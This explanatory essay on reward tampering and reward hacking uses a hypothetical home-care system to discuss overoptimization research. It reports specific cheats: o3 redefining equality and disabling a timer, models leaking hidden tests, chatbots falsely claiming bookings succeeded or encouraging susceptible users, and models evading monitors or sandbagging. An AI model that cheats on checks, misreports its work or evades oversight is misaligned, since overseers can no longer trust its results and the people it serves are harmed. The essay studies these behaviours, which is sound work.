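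### When the agent is still learning what is good

It is hard to write a utility function for something as vague as Maria's wellbeing, especially in terms of a neural network's internal states, which its designers can't easily read. One alternative is an agent that treats rewards as evidence about which utility function is right, but Everitt and Hutter show that such an agent can still tamper.

Their example is a chess program that gives a probability of 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is bad (−1) and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is good (+1). Both hypotheses give 0 to a neutral position. The program can lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. Observing a loss followed by a reward of 1 would make it certain that losing is good, so it gives this plan a value of 1 and prefers it to a neutral position. The plan gets this value by altering the evidence about which outcomes are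 good. Similarly, a home-care system that is unsure whether sedation is good for Maria could sedate her, change the nurse's rating to "excellent", and count the result as a success.

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take an action only if the probabilities it assigns to the rewards it will observe match those implied by its current beliefs about what is good. Losing with a fixed sensor fails this test, because the program predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while its beliefs assign a probability of only 1/3 to a reward of 1 for losing.

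They tried this in a toy world with 20 states, each pairing one of five real situations with one of four ways of treating the reward signal. The ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which the signal had been replaced by the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate signal. The experiment confirms that the mathematics works as intended, but the agents could choose a state directly and knew in advance what each one did to the signal, which a home-care system would have to learn.

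### What the remedy assumes about the concept

A plan might also change the agent's goal, for example by rewriting the program that computes Maria's score so that it always gives 100. The 2019 paper *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* describes the usual answer, which is to simulate the states each plan would lead to and score them with the current reward function. Rewriting the program then doesn't raise a plan's score, because the current program computes that score.

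Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that some learning agents would plan in roughly this way without a special safeguard. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent whose desires attach to concepts in its world model. A separate, simple process edits those desires whenever the reward differs from what the agent expected, and attributes the difference to whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The agent plans according to its current desires, so it can know that seizing its reward button would produce an enormous reward and still not want to seize it.

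Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy is rewarding. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. Since she already predicts it well from the candy, the reward no longer surprises her, and she doesn't come to want the brain signals. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to increase one's reward, which competes with other desires, from a strong drive that outweighs everything else. He thinks almost all humans have only the weak kind and expects something similar in brain-like AI. He still thinks controlling a robot with a reward button is a bad idea, because the robot might want to grab the button. His argument is based mainly on how he thinks human brains learn, and a network trained by other methods may learn differently.

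None of this determines what "Maria is well" refers to in the learned model. It could refer to the wearable giving a healthy reading, which is also a fact about the world. A system with that goal could predict the effects of its plans perfectly, score them by its present standards, and still strap the wearable to the neighbour. The remedy makes a system reject this plan only if its concept classifies Maria as unwell in the predicted scene where she is ill and the neighbour is wearing her sensor. Hibbard's method assumes that designers can use names, descriptions or pictures to write specifications that match the right structure in the model. As the earlier sections showed, a specification learned from untampered nights can match either the person or the evidence.

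Even a specification that matches the person depends on the accuracy of the model. Hibbard's summary, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who, without meaning to delude himself, mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

Everitt and colleagues identify the same weakness in a design that gives the reward program the agent's internal beliefs instead of its raw observations. Taping a picture of a diamond over the camera no longer earns the agent reward, because the agent believes that there is only a picture. But the reward program still has to interpret those beliefs. If it misreads true beliefs in some situations, the agent can earn reward by bringing those situations about.

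The proofs also assume that the agent's scoring program and world model affect the world only through the actions the agent chooses. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) emphasises that a real agent is part of its environment and made of the same kinds of parts. The computer that holds the home-care system's concept is in Maria's house or a data center, and a broad enough set of plans will include some that alter that computer.

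### Searching until the concept is wrong

Suppose the home-care system does use a person concept, but the concept overrates one plan in a million, scoring it above every accurately scored plan even though it would leave Maria ill. If the system considers 100 plans, there is about a 0.01% chance that any of them is overrated. If it considers 10 million, about ten should be overrated, and the chance that none are is about 0.005%. If it always picks the plan with the top score, it will then almost certainly pick one that would leave Maria ill.

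The example assumes that errors are independent and that the planner takes the top score. Real errors tend to cluster. If the concept overrates a plan that puts a cheerful photograph in front of the camera, it will probably overrate many variations on that plan too. A random search may miss the whole cluster, but a search that builds on its best results will keep returning to it once it comes close. Such a search may not need millions of attempts. If each step halved the set of plans still worth considering, about 20 steps would single out one plan in a million.

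The results of this kind of search are easy to see with image classifiers. One can start with random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in whatever direction raises a network's score for a category. In 2015, engineers at Google did this for "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached, probably because the training photographs often showed somebody lifting them. The network could have recognised ordinary photographs of dumbbells correctly without anyone noticing that its concept included arms. In the same year, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved images that a network assigned to familiar categories with over 99% confidence, although people saw only static or abstract patterns.

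A similar search for the footage that best fits "Maria is well" might produce a bright room and a smiling visitor, or something no person would recognise. A home-care system usually can't set every pixel, so it has less freedom than these searches had. But if it can write to the camera feed, it can control what the scoring program receives about as freely as they could.

### Measuring the damage

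Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when people optimize a language model against a learned score. The score comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a human would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable settings). They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then selected answers by a proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

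They applied pressure either by reinforcement learning on the proxy's score or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

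- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off. The gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The peak is where the gold curve's slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted the result at 60,000. That makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

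This table applies the best-of-n formula to two invented reward models with α = 1. The weaker one has β = 0.25 and the stronger one has β = 0.2.

| Answers compared (n) | True gain, weaker model | True gain, stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.16 |
| 10 million | 0.11 | 0.86 |

The weaker model peaks at about 150 answers and the stronger model at about 1,400. The last row is not a forecast, since it lies far outside the range that Gao and colleagues tested, but the table shows how a better reward model can raise the peak and delay it. In the real experiments, the curves changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models gave better gold scores. For reinforcement learning, the same α could be used for every size, so the improvement came from a smaller β.

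More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters didn't exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This counts against the idea that a more capable system automatically exploits a flawed score faster, at least when it only writes answers to prompts.

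Simple random noise in the proxy score would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with equal spread. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then real and half is luck, so the true score keeps rising as selection gets harder. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so some answers must have scored well for reasons that made them bad, as a plan to stop Maria moving might score well because it makes her look peaceful.

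For Maria, the main limitation is that the gold model corresponds to the nurse rather than to her. The experiment measured how far a proxy departs from the process that labelled its training data. If the gold model had scored confident errors above the truth, answers with such errors could have raised both the proxy score and the gold score. Optimizing against a nurse's ratings could therefore do damage before the ratings start to fall.

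### How much pressure the data can support

More recent work relates the safe amount of pressure to the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the basic design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and made as many as 300,000 comparisons. They found that the true gain grows roughly as √min{ln M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developers allow. The formula fitted the results with an R² between 97% and 99%.

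They derive the formula from a simple selection problem. Suppose the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws is then about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. A policy with a divergence budget of K can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K draws. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. If p is the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt, the gain can't be more than

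σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Because of the logarithm, this limit rises slowly as feedback increases. In the most favorable case, where p = 1, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.5σ, and 100 million allow at most 6.2σ. Ten thousand times as much feedback raises the limit by less than 40%. In this model, developers who allow more divergence than about ln(pM) get no further benefit and risk over-optimizing the proxy.

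The same form holds when annotators make random mistakes, if the mistakes are independent given the true quality of the answers. A nurse who marks every motionless patient as asleep violates that condition, so for Maria the formula is better read as a limit on what honest feedback can support than as a guarantee of safety within that limit. The formula also assumes that answers are independent, which leaves out the main reason to hope for a person concept, that learning about one situation should help the network judge others. The close fit suggests that such generalisation did little to improve on the logarithm in the experiments, although the prompts covered code, mathematics and other topics rather than a person's condition.

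Aouad and colleagues also describe a theoretical result by Marklund and colleagues (2026), in which an agent that optimizes a goal over a large space of outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability. But other research they review suggests that combining several reward models, or lowering uncertain scores, can reduce the harm from over-optimization.

### Whether an agent has to take the top score

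Turner replies that a good agent shouldn't look for the plan with the highest evaluation. In 2022 he compared two imaginary children, one who cares about working hard and one who cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. As they get cleverer, the second child has a reason to look for ways to deceive her, but the first doesn't. Turner has no hope of a grader that is right about every plan, so he thinks designers shouldn't rely on pairing a grader with a powerful search. In his view, an agent that cares about Maria would think of a few sensible ways to help her and choose among them, much as people do.

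The plan-search example shows how much this can help. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is good enough for Maria, and one in a million is a mistake that the system overrates enough to pass the bar. If the system stops at the first plan that passes, it has about a 0.1% chance of picking a mistake, even if it could have searched 10 million plans. But this protection depends on the bar being low enough. If Maria has a disease that only one plan in 10 million would cure, and the same mistakes pass the bar, the first plan to pass will be a mistake about 91% of the time.

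The measurements by Gao and colleagues partly support Turner, since moderate selection improved the gold score and the harm came later. But they also show a gap in his reply. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the gold score rose and then fell even though the training procedure did the selecting and the language model didn't have to compare plans. A home-care system that never looks for the highest-scoring plan can therefore still learn habits that exploit the score if its developers train it on that score for long enough. Stopping early helps, and an added penalty on divergence had much the same effect in these experiments, but developers can't tell from the score when to stop.

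Another reply is that larger models may have concepts with fewer errors to find. The results on reward-model size support this, as does the finding that more data helps. Training directly for robustness can also improve it. In 2019 Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained image classifiers to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes. Searches for images that maximised a category then produced much more recognisable objects. But an extremely capable network can still have serious gaps. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won over 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, by luring it into blunders that amateurs can learn to exploit. Size seems to make errors harder to reach without removing them. Whether that is enough for Maria depends on whether the concept improves as fast as the search grows.

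One reply is that an agent can know its own concept may be wrong. If it values Maria's health, a plan that looks good only because of a mistake is worthless to it, so it has a reason to avoid such plans and to check suspiciously good ones. Suppose one plan in 10 million is a real cure and one in a million meets the threshold by mistake. An agent that knew these rates would put the chance that a plan meeting the threshold is a real cure at only about 9%. It might then ask the nurse to look at the plan, or choose a more modest treatment that it understands.

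An agent that values a high evaluation has no reason to avoid plans that exploit the evaluator's mistakes, because it counts those plans as successes. But a planner that always picks the top-scoring plan will choose a fake cure if its concept gives that plan the highest score, say 99 out of 100, even if its designers named the concept "Maria is well". The caution has to be part of how the system searches for and scores plans, and it has to work even on plans that fool the system about whether it is making a mistake.

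Combining several reward models or penalising uncertain scores builds in a crude form of this caution and reduces over-optimization, which is some indirect evidence that the caution can work. But designers imposed these methods, so they don't show that a network trained to care for Maria would develop the same caution by itself.

Developers could test for it in simulation by letting the home-care system choose among 10, 1,000 and then 100,000 plans, without giving it access to the simulated Maria's true outcome. If her health improves and then declines as the number of plans grows, the system is choosing plans that score well because of errors in its concept. A system with the right sort of caution would increasingly reject the highest-scoring plans or ask somebody to check them, and her health would level off instead of falling.

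## What trained models do when the evidence can be changed

In the cases researchers have documented so far, the signal a model corrupts is usually a test result or a user's approval rather than a reading from a wearable. A passed test is evidence that a program works, and a user's thumbs-up is evidence that an answer helped them, much as a healthy pulse reading is evidence that Maria is well.

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. One possible explanation is that the model has no concept of what the person wanted, so it can't tell a shortcut from doing what they wanted. Another is that it has the concept but something else controls its actions. Or its goal may never have been about a person, because training rewarded it for making tests pass and nobody's condition affected the result.

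Asking the model about the shortcut, or reading its internal activity while it takes the shortcut, can show whether it has the concept. If it does, it understands what people want and cheats anyway, either because it learned only to make tests pass or because it generally acts on signals, whatever it knows about the people behind them. These two explanations are harder to separate. Doing so would require putting the model in charge of something like Maria's care, with nothing around that resembles the tests it trained on. A model that had learned only to make tests pass would then have no learned reason to fake her pulse, while one that generally acts on signals would fake it if that was the easiest way to get a good reading.

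### Shortcuts on programming tasks

The lack of a concept explains some early reward hacking well. An agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, went round in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, points out that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented. It therefore couldn't have known that its designers wanted it to race.

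Language models encode much more information about what people want. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained some on a curriculum that started with flattery and ended with a chance to edit their own reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that this took a carefully crafted curriculum and produced the more severe behaviour only in very rare cases. Denison and colleagues' experiment showed that training could lead a model from flattery to tampering, but it didn't estimate how often ordinary training does this.

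A year later METR found cheating in models that nobody had deliberately led towards it. In one task, it asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The scoring program had already worked out the correct answer so that it could check o3's. o3's routine found that answer in the running program and returned it, and switched off a step that the timer needed to measure how long the work took. In another task, o3 redefined the test for equality so that any comparison with the correct result came out true. Both cases closely resemble looping Maria's footage, because o3 changed what the clock and the comparison registered and left the work undone.

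The rate of cheating varied widely by task. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's general set of software tasks. It cheated over 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, including in every run of one task. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on the research tasks, though those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software. The true rates may be higher, because each of METR's two ways of finding cheats missed some that the other caught.

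METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics routine fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. We can conclude that o3 had some concept of what the user wanted in this task. The answers are weaker evidence about what was active inside o3 when it took the shortcut, because a model can work out, when asked, something that played no part in its earlier choice. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its shortcuts did fit the user's intentions, so it may have misunderstood what the user wanted in those cases.

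METR added instructions to one task telling o3 to solve it as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, which suggests that misreading the task was not the only reason o3 cheated. It still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

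The remaining explanations are that the model's concept of a person doesn't govern its actions, or that its goal was never about a person. Some evidence favors the second. METR thinks its tasks are more like the environments where models learn to get high scores than the settings where they learn to comply with users. In many runs of one task, o3 also tried to read an answer key that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because o3 seemed to have learned the behavior by cheating in training. Such behavior is more like a habit learned from tests than a decision to put the score above the user.

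The version with the scientists comes closest to distinguishing the two explanations, but the scientists existed only in the prompt, and METR thought o3 would probably detect that the scenario was contrived. A better test would keep the same loophole in the code but change what the code is used for. In one version the code might count Maria's steps for a chart that nobody reads, and in another it might determine when to call an ambulance for her. If o3 exploited the loophole equally often in both, its concept of her welfare would have little influence on this kind of choice.

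More capable models still cheated. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same supporting software. In some cases, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer.

The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR usually measures ability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

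| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR didn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Someone who looked only at the scores would have credited the model with work it had only appeared to finish.

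### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that cheating on coding tests is connected to how a model treats people. They found that models that learned to cheat (reward hack) in production training environments went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the central result with the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt included hints on how to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. Once the model had learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time. It also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including ones where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking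 the law.

Adding a short passage to the training prompt prevented most of this. The passage told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models cheated just as much, but in the other scenarios they behaved much like models that had never learned to cheat.

The cheating earned the same reward with or without the passage, so a strengthened habit of ending programs early would not easily explain why the passage affected blackmail. A natural explanation is that the network represents whether an act goes against what people want, and that training strengthened acting against what people want only when the cheating did so. This would be evidence against the view that the network has no such concept. It would also mean that a goal that began with test scores can extend to how the network treats people.

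A less interesting explanation is that the model learned to misbehave only when the added passage is present. Running the blackmail scenario with the passage in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations. The effect itself is also uncertain, since Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from such prompts on the models it tested.

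Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same lesson in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, defended the view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

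A home-care system might describe its duties to Maria very well and keep to that description under questioning. Its developers still couldn't infer from those interviews what it would learn if they later trained it with a flawed score.

### Lower rates in newer models

Developers have since reported a good deal less cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for tasks that no honest method could complete. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests.)

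| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 with a prompt against cheating | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview with a prompt against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 24.0% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect in 2025, and Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the screen tasks when told not to. With Mythos Preview, a similar instruction cut cheating on those tasks by about 70%. Its concept of what the user wants apparently influenced its behavior more than in the earlier models, although it still cheated on one in five impossible coding tasks.

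OpenAI reports a sharper change on a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI built the test partly in response to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents in that attack seemed to be acting mainly to find out how their scorer worked. In the test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in production, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

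OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These are real improvements in what the tests measured. It is less clear whether the model's conduct improved as much, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. The system card uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI revised the card a few days after publication to stress that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

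The card also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted an OpenAI employee who works on monitoring as being very worried that the model was deliberately underperforming on safety-related tasks. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how often Astra would do so without being told.

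METR had anticipated this difficulty in its June post. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since a developer that catches obvious cheating would probably catch worse things. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

A count of flags can't show whether a new model misbehaves less or the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. Suppose an old model misbehaves on 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 80% of them, giving 800 flags. A new model with 400 flags might have misbehaved on 500 tasks, if the monitor still catches 80%, or on 1,000 tasks, if it now catches only 40%. To find out which, the developers could plant misbehaviour in the new model's style at a known rate and measure how much of it the monitor catches.

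METR warned in a 2025 report that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to evade the monitor. METR prefers closing the loophole in the scoring program. In Maria's house, that would mean using the detector's alarms to fix the wearable rather than to penalise the system that fooled it.

### When the signal is a person's approval

The models described so far fooled software. Chatbots that learn from their users' ratings are scored by the same people the ratings are supposed to be about.

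Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the example most like Maria's case, a user asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error. After training, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

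In another setting, simulated users discussed a problem such as the temptation to take drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but a few were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage such behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't explicitly mention gullibility.

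An invented example shows what the training procedure gains by this. Suppose susceptible users are 2% of the total.

| What the chatbot does | Approval from ordinary users | Approval from susceptible users | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

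Singling out the susceptible users raises average approval by only 1.4 percentage points. That is enough for training to reinforce the behavior, but small enough that a developer could welcome it as a modest improvement. When 2% of users were susceptible, standard published tests of flattery and toxicity also failed to reveal the behavior, because the trained models scored the same as before.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried sometimes hid the problem. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

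This model clearly has some concept of the user, because it treats otherwise identical users differently depending on their character. But the concept might cover only how a user will respond. To test whether the model also represents what is good for the user, the researchers asked it to reason in a private scratchpad. There, the model almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, though training had never rewarded any reasoning. In rare cases, it openly stated a harmful aim.

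This could be sincere but mistaken concern for the user. Williams and colleagues instead call it motivated reasoning, and note that such traces may not reflect how the model reaches its answers. The model sometimes misread the user's situation to reach the required conclusion, which suggests that the user's likely approval was driving the advice. A dissociation test would be more convincing. The tester could keep a susceptible user's likely approval fixed and change whether the habit is dangerous, for example by replacing heroin with knitting, then keep the danger fixed and change the likely approval. If the advice changes only with approval, then any concept the model has of the user's good isn't governing the advice. A probe for danger, trained on other conversations, could show whether the model has that concept.

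All these users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. The researchers also note that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about who will rate it. Maria's system has plenty of information about her, so if her ratings counted toward its score, it could learn that she rates it highly after a cheerful chat and badly after it mentions the doctor.

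Real users approve of some answers that are bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

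They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more candid one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to take steps such as apologising. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained a chatbot on those ratings would be rewarding flattery, even though it made people less willing to repair their relationships.

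Flattery may be hard to separate from qualities people reasonably want, such as empathy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 877 people across three samples read conversations with chatbots and rated the chatbots. The ones they found more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic. If empathy and flattery usually occur together, a network that learns from approval gets little information about which of the two it should provide.

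Users sometimes object to flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, conspicuously flattering. VentureBeat describes users complaining that OpenAI's models had become overly deferential. Public complaint can correct flattery that people notice, but it's less likely to correct the kind in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where people preferred the chatbot that misled them.

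### Where flattery comes from

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models flatter because people reward flattery. It measured three openly documented models after each stage of their training: pretraining, then training on example answers, then preference training, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. Two of the models also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

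After training on example answers, each model's flattery score was at least 92% of its later score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The kind of flattery matters a great deal, as the figures for OLMo 3 show.

| Test for OLMo 3 | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
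|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

These results make it less likely that flattery is mainly a learned way of getting good ratings, because a pretrained network has never received a rating. If a passage begins with someone stating their political views, the most likely continuation usually agrees with them, so a network that predicts text well will appear to flatter the writer. It might even have an excellent concept of that person, although its goal isn't to help or please them.

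Later training still matters, since OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by nearly 12 points in the final stage, which rewarded correct solutions rather than human approval. The study doesn't isolate the cause, and it used other models to judge the answers. It tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger commercial systems could differ.

A tester could check whether a model agrees with a user out of imitation or to win approval by changing who will rate the answer while keeping the user's opinion the same. A model that only continues the conversation in the usual way should give the same answer whether the rater is the user or a strict examiner, while one that has learned to seek approval should shift towards what the examiner would approve of. Neither result would show concern for the user, which would require the answer to change with the facts. For example, a system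 that tracks Maria's condition should respond differently to "I'm fine, it's just indigestion" if she has also mentioned a pain in her left arm.

The same test would help interpret recent reductions in sycophancy. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, except for what it calls "wet blanket" responses. A model can become less sycophantic by disagreeing with everyone a little more, without getting better at judging who is right.

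### The case that models stay well-meaning

Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025) sees this record as mostly good news. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argues that the traditional fear has been fairly tested. If optimization pressure on imperfect scores gave models alien goals, he says, the growing amount of reinforcement learning should have made them worse, but they have become better at doing what developers intend. He had expected much more reward hacking than there was, and thought each release reduced it. He is fairly but not fully convinced of this.

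His explanation is that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining, and that later training quickly steers them toward the good part of what they learned. When a model cheats, it can tell that it is doing wrong. He cites the effect of telling models that cheating is acceptable, which he takes as a sign that cheating normally spreads because the model comes to see itself as bad. He also thinks reports of deception often involve a model obeying a hint. In one well-known test, a trading model made an illegal trade after its managers stressed how much they were relying on it, and system prompts that clearly forbade or encouraged such behaviour moved the rate to nearly 0% or nearly 100%.

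This is a serious argument, and Mythos Preview's response to prompts against cheating supports it. So do the low rates of cheating in ordinary use, where even o3 cheated in under 1% of runs on METR's general tasks. But we would expect a model to know it is doing wrong if it had a concept of a person that didn't govern its actions. That knowledge is reassuring only to the extent that it changes what the model does, and o3 mostly kept cheating. Other researchers have also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raises the rate at which models exploit flawed specifications.

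Readers of the essay disagreed about whether everyday fabrications count as lies. One said that models lied to him daily. He had asked a model for quotations from a scanned document it couldn't read, and it invented some that were just what he had been hoping for. Another reader thought there was no need to call this lying, because an invented quotation will resemble the one the user asked for, just as a made-up output from a weather service will resemble a weather report. The first reader replied that the model probably had the information that it couldn't read the file and withheld it because a confident answer looked better.

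They could settle this disagreement by looking inside the network. If a probe trained on readable and unreadable files indicated "unreadable" while the model was producing the quotations, the information was in the network but didn't control the report. If the probe found nothing, the model may have had no internal record of the failure. A home-care system that reports a pulse when the wearable has sent no data raises the same question.

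Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible tasks even when the prompt asked it to say so if a task couldn't be done. Anthropic's system card describes the same model as broadly well-aligned, with low rates of undesirable behaviour. These descriptions can both be accurate, because impossible tasks are rare in ordinary use. But the rare cases matter for Maria, because a system that behaves well whenever good care is possible might still falsify the record on a night when nothing it can do will help her.

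A February 2026 reply to this line of thought argued that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse, count against alignment by default. Garriga-Alonso had already argued that jailbreaks confuse a model about how to weigh helpfulness against harm, without making it malicious. He may be right about malice, but the reply still has some force, because a jailbreak changes the wording of a request without changing the harm that granting it would do. If harm to people determined the model's choice, rewording the request shouldn't reverse that choice so easily.

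*Alignment By Default*, a later Cosmos Institute essay with the same title as Wentworth's, sets aside misuse by hostile people as a separate problem and focuses on how models go wrong unprompted. Mythos Preview attacked a grading model that had rejected its work. In rare cases it also used a forbidden method to find an answer, then solved the problem again by a permitted method to avoid detection. The essay likens this behaviour to that of an overworked employee rather than an alien optimizer. It cites research in which Anthropic found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. Strengthening the desperation pattern led to more blackmail in a test, and weakening the calm pattern led to more corner-cutting.

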